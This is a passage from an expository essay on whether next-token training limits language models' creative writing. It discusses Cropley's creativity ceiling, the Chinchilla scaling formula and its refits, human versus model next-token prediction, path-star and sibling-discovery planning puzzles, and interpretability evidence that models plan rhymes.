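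The same formula would cap human authors too. If you run a language model over *Macbeth* and calculate E(1 − E) from the probability of each word, no word will score above 0.25. According to Dolan, Cropley holds that human creators can combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness, whereas in a language model more of one means less of the other. But readers judge the text itself, and a sentence doesn't become less effective because a model gave it a low probability. The two scores differ because Cropley applies a more generous rule to people than to machines.

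A series of likely word choices can produce a passage that nobody has written before. If a model writes twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, no single choice is surprising, but the probability of the whole passage is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. This doesn't make the passage good, since most bland passages of that length are also new. But it does mean that a story's novelty can't be judged from the novelty of its words, and a startling plot can be told in plain sentences.

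Finally, Dolan notes that the calculation assumes simple methods of choosing tokens and leaves out elaborate prompting and human editing. If one in a hundred of a model's poems is both novel and good, someone who generates 200 has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one such poem. If the model picks it out instead of a person, the model gets credit for the selection, and the question becomes whether models can judge poems well enough to do this.

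### Cropley's defence and his critics

Cropley limits his claim to current designs. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), he said that models can never reach professional standards "under current design principles", and that expert-level creativity would need a new architecture whose ideas aren't tied to past statistical patterns. He said a skilled writer can occasionally produce something both original and effective, but a language model never will. He also argued that generating something is not the same as creating it, and that people overrate models because most people are below average in creativity themselves.

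The percentiles are Dolan's best evidence, but they don't support a ceiling. They show how typical outputs of particular models ranked among human ones, whereas a ceiling concerns the best outputs. A writer whose average story is mediocre may still occasionally write an excellent one. To find a ceiling, researchers would have to check whether the best outputs stopped improving as models grew. It is also unclear what "current design principles" covers, since developers already train models on rewards as well as on next tokens. Dolan mentions reinforcement learning that gives novelty more weight as a subject for future research, which suggests that the ceiling might move without a new architecture.

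Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* collected reactions, mostly from people who run marketing, publishing or consulting firms. Iliya Rybchin, an AI consultant, called the ceiling a mathematical error. He argued that people also recombine stored patterns, and that whoever has the most patterns to connect will be the most creative. His argument offers a rival theory of creativity without identifying an error in the mathematics. The theory also isn't obviously true, because a library holds more patterns than any novelist without being more creative. James Lei, who runs a legal technology company, described creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose". He thinks models already do well where a brief supplies the purpose and someone can measure quality, but struggle with long projects in which they must set their own agenda.

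Alesha Brown, a publisher, agrees with Cropley that models lack something important but doesn't think he has proved it. She said that no model decides to make a film about a childhood trauma at the risk of losing the people close to it. She called this an argument about agency and depth, not "an ironclad mathematical proof". Her version is easier to defend because it is about whether models have purposes of their own. It doesn't depend on a formula for novelty, and brilliant writing by a model wouldn't refute it.

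Paul DeMott, who works in search marketing, thinks critics who make such claims keep changing their test, saying first that machines lacked intent, then emotional richness, then originality. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström makes the same complaint about mathematics. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), he describes a colleague who had just heard news of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Häggström credits AI with a part in the proof, but the colleague told him that AI was still incapable of genuine creativity because no AI had independently come up with a question of that stature. Critics who change their test after every success deserve some suspicion, but solving a problem that others have posed is a different ability from choosing which problem is worth posing.

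### Abilities learned as means

Cropley's calculation fails, but the design-constraint argument doesn't depend on it. The argument depends on premise 3, that a model fails to learn what its objective does not reward. In its strict form, this premise is false. An objective determines which results are rewarded, but a system may learn many other things because they help it get those results. A chess program trained only on wins and losses learns to protect its queen, although nobody rewards it for having a queen. Similarly, a language model may learn to follow a plot because doing so helps it predict the words.

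The loss roughly indicates how strong the incentive is. Suppose the last page of the crime story names the poisoner and there are four suspects. A model that does not use the clues gives each name a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39 on that token. A model that connects the letter, the poison and the widow's good spirits gives her name a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The objective therefore rewards the second model for inferring the plan, but averaged over a story of 5,000 tokens, the advantage is less than 0.0003 per token, and the model could gain far more from better spelling and grammar.

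Both sides can use this arithmetic. A sceptic will say that such a weak signal teaches plots slowly or not at all, especially if the model can use a shortcut to predict most of the text from the author's earlier words. An optimist will say that a small model uses its capacity on grammar, and that once a larger model has mastered grammar, its remaining improvement comes from weak signals like this one. Premise 3 then depends on how much a model of a given size learns from a weak incentive, which experiments on planning and comparisons across model sizes can address.

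The strength of the premise depends on the part of creative intent in question. It is weak for departure from the usual, because the objective rewards a model for giving rare choices their proper probability. It is open for the governing plan, because the reward for planning is small and training may bypass it. It is strongest for having a purpose of one's own, because a model can lower its loss by inferring that a crime writer wants readers to love a murderer, and the loss is the same whether or not the model wants anything of the kind itself.

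## What scaling laws measure and what they leave out

Scaling laws describe how a language model's prediction loss falls steadily as the model grows. Optimists about creative writing often start from this trend, but showing that better prediction leads to better stories requires further evidence.

### The formula and its constants

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When neither data nor compute limited performance, doubling a model's parameters cut its loss by about 5 per cent. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, hardly mattered. The researchers saw no sign of the trend levelling off but expected it to eventually, because language is partly unpredictable.

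Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used the same compute for four times as many parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted every type of text in a large test collection better than Gopher did, including books and film subtitles.

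Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have.
- N is the number of parameters. A and α fix how much loss a model's limited size adds, and how quickly that part shrinks as the model grows.
- D is the number of training tokens. B and β do the same for limited data.

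Cropley's formula for creativity also contains an E and an N, but there they mean effectiveness and novelty.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The top row of this table is Chinchilla, and each row below it has ten times the parameters and ten times the text of the one before, which takes about a hundred times the compute:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, with the floor of 1.69 |
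|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the distance to the floor. The model in the top row typically assigns the true next token a probability of about 14 per cent, the model in the next row 16 per cent, and a perfect predictor 18 per cent.

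These constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. They found that the original search for the best constants had stopped too early, which one of the original lead authors confirmed, and that rounding had made the fit worse. Their constants put the floor at 1.82 and the losses in the first two rows at 1.97 and 1.89. The old forecast for the 700-billion-parameter model, 1.81, is just below the new floor. Correcting the fit raised the floor by about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute was supposed to lower the loss.

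Researchers are still revising both the formula and its constants. On one set of training runs, the version proposed in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of the original formula's error in forecasts for larger models, but it did little better on the most distant forecasts. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) compares the difficulty of choosing between fits to that of choosing between the witnesses' conflicting accounts of one event in the film *Rashomon*.

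The floor also depends on the text. For *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of a web collection, made by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. Every constant in the formula changed with the version, including the floor, E. So E is not a fixed property of human language, and nobody can say exactly how close a given model is to perfect prediction.

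### What the floor contains

Hoffmann and colleagues describe E as the "entropy of natural text". *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines this entropy using a perfect predictor's average surprise at the next token after seeing the previous *n* tokens. This average falls as *n* grows, because a longer context rules out more continuations, and it approaches a limit called the entropy rate.

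If a story spends twenty pages on a widow buying poison and dodging a policeman, those pages would lower a perfect predictor's loss on what she does with a letter. The loss wouldn't be zero, because the author could still have her burn the letter or hide it in the piano.

The implications for creative intent are a matter of interpretation, since nobody has built a perfect predictor. Such a predictor would match the spread of writers' choices, but nothing in the loss would favour one choice over another or supply a reason for making it. The loss floor also combines every kind of unpredictability, including inspired plot twists, misprints, telephone numbers and minor characters' names.

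A perfect predictor, with its loss at the floor, could still write a story with an excellent plan. If it happened to pick "ate", it would continue as the writers who chose "ate" did, and some of them had a poisoning in mind. But it would write excellent stories only as often as they occur in human text. To do better than that, someone has to request excellent stories, select them or train for them.

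Real models stop short of the floor, and the remaining distance can include a lot that they haven't learned. In the earlier example, working out which of four suspects was the poisoner lowered a model's loss by less than 0.0003 per token over a whole story. The 700-billion-parameter model in the table is 0.12 above the floor, more than 400 times as much. A model could therefore come much closer to the floor and still fail to identify the poisoner. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the distance from the floor is a better measure than the loss itself, and that even a small reduction in it might bring a large gain in quality, which favours the optimists. Their suggestion is compatible with the poisoner example, because the size of a drop in loss doesn't reveal what the model learned.

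Small differences per token also add up over a long work. At 0.12 per token, the evidence that a person rather than the model wrote a 5,000-token story comes to about 600 on the same logarithmic scale. A judge who knew both sets of probabilities exactly would need only 3 for odds of twenty to one. Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic, uses an estimate that a model would need about 10³⁵ operations of training to write text the length of a scientific manuscript that was indistinguishable from a person's. That is around ten billion times the rough figure given earlier for DeepSeek's largest model. But real readers are much easier to satisfy than this ideal judge, and much of the difference may lie in things they would never notice. A story can also be very good even if readers can tell that a model wrote it.

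### From lower loss to new abilities

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. They compared the loss to the total output of an economy, which can grow smoothly without any indication of which technologies caused the growth.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to forecast abilities directly. They mention writing books as one of the abilities people care about, but they tested grade-school mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They used Pythia, a family of base models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of text. Each model attempted 128 problems many times. The researchers then fitted a curve of the same general shape as Hoffmann's:

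−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^a

Here C is pretraining compute, the pass rate is the share of problems solved within a set number of attempts, and E₀, C₀ and *a* are fitted constants. To test the curve, they hid the result of the model trained with the most compute and predicted it from models trained with less. With one attempt per problem, the error settled at about 10 per cent of the logarithm of the pass rate once the largest model in the fit had at least a hundredth of the hidden model's compute. Forecasts fitted only to smaller models were unreliable.

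They also predicted the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. These forecasts were about as good, and the constants stayed nearly the same even when the fit used only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. This is fairly direct support for the scaling argument, because as a model gives a good solution a higher probability, it also becomes more likely to produce a correct one.

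Doing the same for fiction is harder. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and its worked solutions resemble each other. If a model assigns a high probability to the published story of the widow, that shows only that it predicts this story well. The model could have written countless other good stories from the same request, and no program can check whether it did.

The fitted limits in this study are also unreliable. For a single attempt, the compute curve levels off at a pass rate of about 14 per cent. A second curve fitted to the same results, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, levels off at about 2 per cent. Later models with other training data and post-training solve nearly all problems of this kind. A permanent limit on creative ability inferred from a fitted curve could be wrong by just as much.

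Cagnetta and colleagues also support the scaling argument by explaining why more text helps. Any finite collection of text contains coincidental links between words, and this noise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tokens. A model can learn to use a word some distance back only when the true statistical link at that distance stands out from the noise. Links weaken with distance, so a larger collection lets the model use words further back. If a link becomes half as strong whenever the distance doubles, reaching twice as far back takes four times as much text.

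From this they derive how quickly the loss falls with data. The exponent for data is γ/(2β), where β is the rate at which links weaken with distance (a different quantity from Hoffmann's β) and γ is the rate at which the remaining uncertainty falls with longer context. They measured both rates in two collections, and the predicted exponent closely matched the learning curves of small models trained on them.

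A crime story depends on clues that lie far apart, so this mechanism is encouraging for anyone who expects data to teach plotting. But the theory covers only the case where data is the bottleneck, and it predicts the loss, not the quality of stories. It also works from links between pairs of tokens across a whole collection. Letters and poisonings may rarely go together in fiction generally, however tightly one author connects them. (One of the two collections, TinyStories, consists of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so its statistics aren't even those of human storytelling.)

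In mid-2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against relying on scaling laws in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They said the laws describe only the fall in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and also measures next-token prediction. They argued that users care about new abilities, and no law guarantees that these will keep appearing. Narayanan and Kapoor added that a trend can stop without warning, as the rise in processor clock speeds did in the 2000s.

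They were right about what the laws measure. Their stronger claim, that no regularity connects scale with future abilities, looks weaker since Schaeffer and colleagues found an exception, but so far that exception covers only one kind of problem with checkable answers. Models have gained many abilities since mid-2024, but partly through reinforcement learning, so their progress isn't a clean test of pretraining. A falling loss is not evidence that stories are becoming more original. To check that, researchers have to score the output of models of different sizes.

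### People at the models' own task

Language models already predict text better than people do, so if better prediction were enough for better writing, they should also write better than people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured how well people predict text with an online game in which players read a passage from the web and guess each next token. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

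Part of the gap may come from tokens that are fragments of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, though this also removed many rare names that models can predict and people can't. In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next, and the researchers estimated human perplexity from the answers. People again did worse than fairly small models. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, including that everyone assigns the same probabilities.

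A 125-million-parameter model can beat people at next-token prediction, but it can't write a crime story as well as they can. Language models passed human-level loss long ago, so reaching that level isn't enough to produce human-level writing.

Further improvement in prediction may still be useful. The score is an average over all tokens, so a small model could predict grammar and stock phrases better than people do, but do worse on the few words that depend on the whole story. Shlegeris and colleagues discuss a figure that would fit this explanation. On passages chosen so that the last word depends on a broad context, OpenAI put human perplexity at about 1 to 2, compared with 3 for GPT-3. They point out that OpenAI gave no source for the human number.

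Predicting text better than people do is also different from making the same guesses they make. Psychologists study human guesses with the cloze task, in which many people complete the same unfinished sentence. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared the predictions of Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with human answers to 3,085 sentences, each completed by at least a hundred people. One sentence was "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The most common human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The top five guesses of a 160-million-parameter model included "swarm" and "bee", but also "new" and "pest". The largest model's top five had "colony" and what was probably the start of "wasp" instead of "new" and "pest".

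Larger models generally ranked the human answers in an order closer to people's own. They also relied less on short stock sequences of words. The correlation between a model's guesses and counts of five-word sequences fell from 0.57 for a 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 for the largest. But every model gave the human answers too little probability. The best model gave only about 25 per cent to words that three in four people had chosen.

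Jacobs and Grobol also compared which words each source treated as similar in meaning. They looked at the twenty nearest neighbours of each word and found that the overlap between models and people rose only from 48.7 to 49.8 per cent as model size increased fortyfold, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The test format may explain the low probabilities. People filling in a blank at the end of a sentence look for a noun that finishes it, but in ordinary text the sentence about bees might well continue with an adjective, so a good predictor should keep some probability for "new" or "large". The models were also small by current standards and had no post-training, and Jacobs and Grobol warn that the results may not carry over to systems trained with reinforcement learning. Even a perfect match would show only that a model could predict what most people would say, whereas the crime writer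 knew the common answer and chose something else for her widow to do.

### How much text is left, and what more of it would add

Under Hoffmann's formula, training at the scale in the bottom row of the table would take 140 trillion tokens of text, more than four times the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. It is hard to estimate how much good human text remains, because the answer depends on what counts as good and on what developers will pay. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was not meaningful to ask when developers would "run out". They expected that there would always be more text but that it would cost more and more, especially now that copyright holders want payment.

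They did think that developers had already used all the readily available sources by mid-2024. YouTube holds about 150 billion minutes of video, but they expected a full transcription to yield far less than the 15 trillion tokens used for Meta's Llama 3, because so much of the video has no useful speech. In late 2023, the imaginary sceptic in Patel's debate was more pessimistic, expecting high-quality text to run out within a year and an eventual shortfall of a factor of 100,000. Training sets have kept growing despite these warnings, and DeepSeek's is more than twice the size of Llama 3's. But token counts don't show how much of the text was written by people or was worth reading.

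Books are much scarcer than web pages, and they matter more for long plans. Chinchilla's developers had a collection of about four million books. They trained on 420 billion tokens from it, which made up 30 per cent of the training tokens and three quarters of the collection, so the full collection held roughly 560 billion. Even if every book were a novel, the collection would supply only 0.4 per cent of the 140 trillion tokens in the bottom row. Developers can repeat the books or find more, but most of any very large training set must come from other sources.

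One possible source is text that models write. Ardalani and colleagues found that mixing natural text with documents rewritten by a language model gave better results than either alone, and that the best mixture changed with scale. This is risky for fiction, because a model told to make a document clearer and more coherent might have the widow read her letter, which would remove the choice that made the story worth learning from.

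Models can also produce useful training data by playing against themselves, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did at the board game Go. The rules of Go determine who won, so no human had to judge whether the system played well. Patel's sceptic objects that new reasoning has no such win condition, and the objection applies even more strongly to a short story.

More text would help with some parts of the gap and not others. Finished novels reflect their authors' plans, so a model trained on more of them sees more examples of openings that suit their endings. They rarely come with a record of how they were written, which Wang and colleagues also wanted models to learn from. Briefs, together with the drafts and corrections that followed, would help a model learn what a user intends, but a million more finished novels would contain very few of these. It is hard to see how more text could help give a model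 a purpose of its own. Novels and authors' letters are already full of people explaining what they want and why, and another trillion tokens of them would mainly make a model better at predicting such explanations.

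## Whether training on one token at a time prevents planning

A crime writer who wants a letter on page one to matter on the last page usually has to settle the ending before she finishes the opening. A language model, however, trains on the finished story in reading order. To test whether this training can teach a model to plan ahead, some researchers train small models on puzzles that require it. Others look inside fluent models for signs of words they haven't written yet.

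### A puzzle that models fail

The clearest failure comes from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, which tests models on a very simple maze, the path-star graph. Several arms lead out from a central starting point. Each arm is a chain of numbered points, and the goal is the last point on one of the arms. Suppose that a star has two arms:

- 7 → 12 → 31 → 64
- 7 → 45 → 20 → 9

The model sees the six links in random order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 9. It has to write out the path 7, 45, 20, 9. Only the step from 7 to 45 is difficult, because the model has to know which arm ends at 9. The easy way to find out is to work backwards. The only link to 9 comes from 20, and the only link to 20 comes from 45.

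Ordinary training doesn't teach models to do this. During training, the model receives the correct earlier points each time it predicts the next one. Given 45, it can find the one link that starts there and copy the other end, 20. The same shortcut then gives it 9. The researchers call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues. The shortcut fails on the first step, because two links start at 7.

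The first step is also hard to learn by itself. Once the shortcut predicts the later points perfectly, the model learns nothing more from them about working back from the goal. It could still learn this from the first step, but it would have to chain several look-ups together and would get no partial credit if one was wrong. If a model had ten possible operations at each stage, a five-stage solution would be one of 100,000 combinations and a twenty-stage solution one of 10²⁰. The researchers argue that, under assumptions like these, learning time grows exponentially with the length of the path.

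They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of each shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of paths that the largest network, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, got entirely right.

| Arms | Path length | Guessing an arm | Ordinary training | Answer reversed | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
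| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With *d* arms, the accuracy after ordinary training is about 1/*d*, which is what a model would score by picking an arm at random and following it. To check whether the trained models were doing this, the researchers gave them a random first step. On every shape except the one with twenty arms, the models followed the arm it was on to its end more than 95 per cent of the time, wherever the goal was. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and Mamba, which has a different architecture, also did no better than guessing.

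"Answer reversed" means that the model was trained to write the path from the goal back to the start. No step then needs foresight, and even the two smaller networks solved every shape except the one with twenty arms. The training objective is still next-token prediction, so it causes the failure only when the order of the answer requires foresight.

"Answer hidden" refers to teacherless training, a form of multi-token training. The researchers replaced the correct path in the model's input with dummy symbols, so it had to predict every point from the graph alone. Without the shortcut, GPT-2 Large learned the last points first and worked back to the difficult point. But this kind of training is hard, and GPT-2 Large failed completely on the longest paths and on graphs with twenty arms. The smaller networks failed on almost everything.

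A more familiar objection to next-token models is that their mistakes pile up as they write. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error. The model may still have learned a good plan, and a program that checks its work and backtracks could correct the errors. Checking and backtracking would not fix the failure in the path-star puzzle, because the model never learned a plan during training.

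### Whether stories resemble the puzzle

The researchers suspect that stories cause the same problem. In their example, Alex and Bob are friends who want to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly turns on Alex, loses the fight, and reveals as he dies that he was a double agent who failed on purpose. The story's author must have had this explanation in mind when writing the betrayal. A model in training sees the betrayal before the explanation, so it can learn to predict the explanation from the betrayal. The researchers conjecture that it would then write arbitrary betrayals and force explanations onto them afterwards, however many stories it had trained on.

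For the widow's story, this would mean that a model learns to work out who the poisoner is, as a reader does, but not to plant clues for an ending that doesn't exist yet.

Nobody has tested the conjecture, and the researchers say that they have no formal proof, that they haven't shown the failure in very large models, and that it may not carry over to ordinary text. Stories also differ from the maze in two ways that should make them easier. First, a wrong first step in the maze rules out the correct answer, but many good endings can follow from a widow eating a letter. A model that opens without a plan can still reach a good ending if it is good enough at working out what its opening might mean. Second, a model gains nothing in training from half a solution to the maze, but if it half guesses where a story is going, it will predict many of the story's words slightly better.

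### Puzzles with many right answers

The maze is also a poor proxy for a request for a story, because such a request has no single correct answer. Nagarajan and colleagues designed four tasks in which a model has to produce many different answers that follow a hidden rule.

In the sibling discovery task, each parent has many children. The model trains on triples drawn from a family tree it never sees, each naming two children and then their parent, and it has to write new triples. The researchers compare this to a joke: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline connects shoes and spies, which otherwise have little in common, so the writer needed it first, even though it comes last.

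In the triangle discovery task, a model trains on individual links in a network of 999 points and on some of the network's triangles, which are sets of three points that are all linked to one another. It then has to name other triangles, which requires getting three links right at once from memory. A scientist has to do something similar to notice a feedback loop in which A promotes B, B promotes C and C promotes A.

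The two construction tasks don't involve any stored facts. In one, the model writes a jumbled list of links that a reader could rearrange into a single closed circle. In the other, the links form a single line. Two lists count as duplicates if they differ only in the names of their points, just as two crime stories with the same plot and different names would.

The researchers score a model by what they call algorithmic creativity:

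algorithmic creativity = (number of different outputs that follow the rule and are not in the training data) / (total number of outputs)

Suppose a model writes eight triples. Three break the rule, two copy training examples, and one repeats another triple in the batch. That leaves two, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. A model can't score well by writing nonsense, copying training examples, or repeating one good triple. But the score doesn't measure whether anyone would enjoy the result, and the researchers say their tasks test only some of the skills that creativity requires.

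Next-token training should make sibling discovery take much more data to learn than it needs to. The efficient method is to choose a parent and then two of its children, which only requires learning which children belong to which parent. With 5 parents and 500 children each, that is 2,500 facts. But in the training examples both children come before the parent, so the model can predict the parent by looking up the one they share. It never learns to choose the parent first, and has to predict the second child directly from the first. There are about 1.25 million such pairs, 500 times the number of facts. The training set had 50,000 triples, enough to show which children belong to which parent but far too few to cover the pairs.

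The results broadly fit this account. For Gemma, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, mixing teacherless training with ordinary training raised the score nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks, and also raised scores on the construction tasks. In almost all settings, the main weakness of ordinary training was that models copied their training data. Among small models of about 90 million parameters, diffusion models scored up to five times as high as a next-token model. A diffusion model starts with every position blank and fills in the whole sequence over many rounds, so no token has to come first. Teacherless training helped transformers of that size much less.

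Putting the parent first in each triple helped next-token training, but the model still scored far below one with multi-token training on the original order. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that the shortcut was the whole problem, because the reordering should then have fixed it.

The advantage almost disappeared on real text. Among GPT-2 models trained to summarise news articles, the larger ones wrote slightly more varied summaries with multi-token training on one collection, at the same quality. The gain was unreliable on a second collection. Summaries leave little room for invention, so this is a weak test, but it is a reason not to expect fivefold gains in fiction.

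### What the two results imply for scaling

Nagarajan and colleagues describe the earlier path-star result as an impossibility result, because next-token learning breaks down completely unless data or compute grows exponentially. Their own finding is about data inefficiency, since next-token models do learn the tasks, but badly for the amount of data they get.

Ten times as many novels would make almost no difference if writing a plot is like the path-star puzzle. If it is like sibling discovery, more novels would help, but it is unclear how many would be needed. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap between next-token and multi-token training to close with enough data. But when they trained a small model on increasing numbers of sibling triples, multi-token training came close to the best achievable score, while next-token training still fell short at the largest number they tried.

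If fiction required 500 times as much training data, developers couldn't find it, because they have only a few million books to train on. The factor for real plots is unknown and may be far smaller, since in the puzzle it depends on how many children each parent has, and stories have no obvious equivalent. Larger models may also learn more from each book, but neither study provides much evidence on this, because its largest models were tiny by current standards. The alternative to more data is to change the training, as DeepSeek partly did with a secondary objective of predicting later tokens.

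### Settling on an idea first

Part of the difficulty may come from when randomness is introduced. A model that makes a random choice at every token has to consider many possible ideas at once and average their predictions for the next word. Nagarajan and colleagues instead put the randomness at the start, a method they call seed-conditioning. They attached a string of ten random capital letters to each training example, then had the trained model write from new random strings.

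The strings had no connection to the examples, yet the models turned them into varied and original answers even when they always picked the most probable token. Longer strings worked better. Without a seed string, the 2-billion-parameter model scored close to zero at any temperature because it kept returning to a single answer. The researchers suggest that a seed lets the model settle on one idea before it writes, as a mystery author might first decide that the widow is guilty. But they say they don't understand why it works.

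The method requires specially training the model. Seeds made no difference to diffusion models or to the variety of news summaries. In the small transformer, the advantage on the sibling and triangle tasks appeared only when sampling was restricted to the 50 most probable tokens.

### Planned words inside trained models

These puzzles show what small models fail to learn from narrow training data. Commercial models train on far more varied text, and at least one of them plans its rhymes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, by breaking its internal activity into components that each stand for a recognisable concept. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts the study's central example, in which Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued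 "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Components for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before Haiku had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected "green", Haiku ended the line with that word, although it doesn't rhyme.

The middle of the line changed along with its ending, because a line that ends with a hungry rabbit needs a comparison and one that ends with a habit doesn't. This change is much stronger evidence of a plan than a well-fitting rhyme would be.

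Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence for planning consists of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. Haiku had also been through post-training, so its planning might not come from next-token prediction.

To answer these doubts, Maar and colleagues used a simpler method to test 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, nearly all in both base and post-trained versions. They recorded a model's average internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the model's activity at the end of a new "sick" line. If the model then rhymed its next line with "pain", the altered activity must have influenced a word several words later. In most models, this worked about as often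 as the model rhymed without interference. It worked much less well in the weakest rhymers, the base versions of a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter model.

The researchers also checked whether the rest of the line prepared for the rhyme. One model followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to finish what was left. If the line had been leading up to its rhyme, the model should still rhyme with "brick" more often than chance. All 23 models did so. The result was similar for questions: when the researchers steered a model from an answer like "eye" to one like "heart", it also changed the article before the noun from "an" to "a".

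The base versions planned less than the post-trained versions, but they did plan, so training on ordinary text can produce some planning without preference training or reinforcement learning.

Maar and colleagues traced how the plan reaches the later words in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Two attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from earlier words to later ones, accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets. They attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but affected the choice of words mainly towards the end of the second line. They contributed little to planned answers to questions, which relied on other parts of the network. A model that can plan a rhyme may therefore have no general ability to plan.

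### How planning grows with model size

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning strictly. A model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Detecting a representation of a future word isn't enough. A model that has written "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next even without that representation.

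Researchers tested five post-trained Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to predict the noun in advance to choose "an" over the much more common "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

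Some of the smaller models could work out the answer but didn't use it in time to choose the verb. Told that four of five dogs had left, they wrote "there are 1 dog".

When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the components for "accountant", the models that had succeeded became less likely to write "an". Where a model had failed, boosting such components to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. So these models had the beginnings of the mechanism but didn't use it reliably. The effect of boosting was much weaker when the rest of the network's components were held fixed, which means that most of it normally passes through an intermediate step that chooses the article. This counts against the simpler explanation that activity for "accountant" directly raises the probability of "an" because the two words go together, without anything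 worth calling a plan.

Couplets were harder, and the largest model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. It wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan and used the first line to find the rhyme sound only near the end. Steering could change the rhyme, so the model was planning ahead. But the words it wrote under steering led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

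This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who found preparation for the rhyme in every model, including several from the Qwen-3 family. Differences between the tests could explain much of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so even slight preparation would show up. One of their steered lines was "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "light" is easy to guess from "bathed in a golden". A model could score well on this test by planning three or four words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while they compared the two versions of the line, and the steering may have produced the rhyme in both versions and hidden a small difference. Their automatic search also missed many of the components involved in rhyming. Together, the two studies suggest that open models of this size prepare for a rhyme over a short phrase more often than over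 a whole line.

A further experiment supports the same conclusion. For some couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found model components that promote a particular upcoming word. They boosted these components while the models continued 100 simple children's stories. Among the continuations that made sense and included the word, the larger models more often built a phrase around it, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But they found such components for only a small minority of couplets, and the result depended on the strength of the boost.

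### From a rhyme to a story

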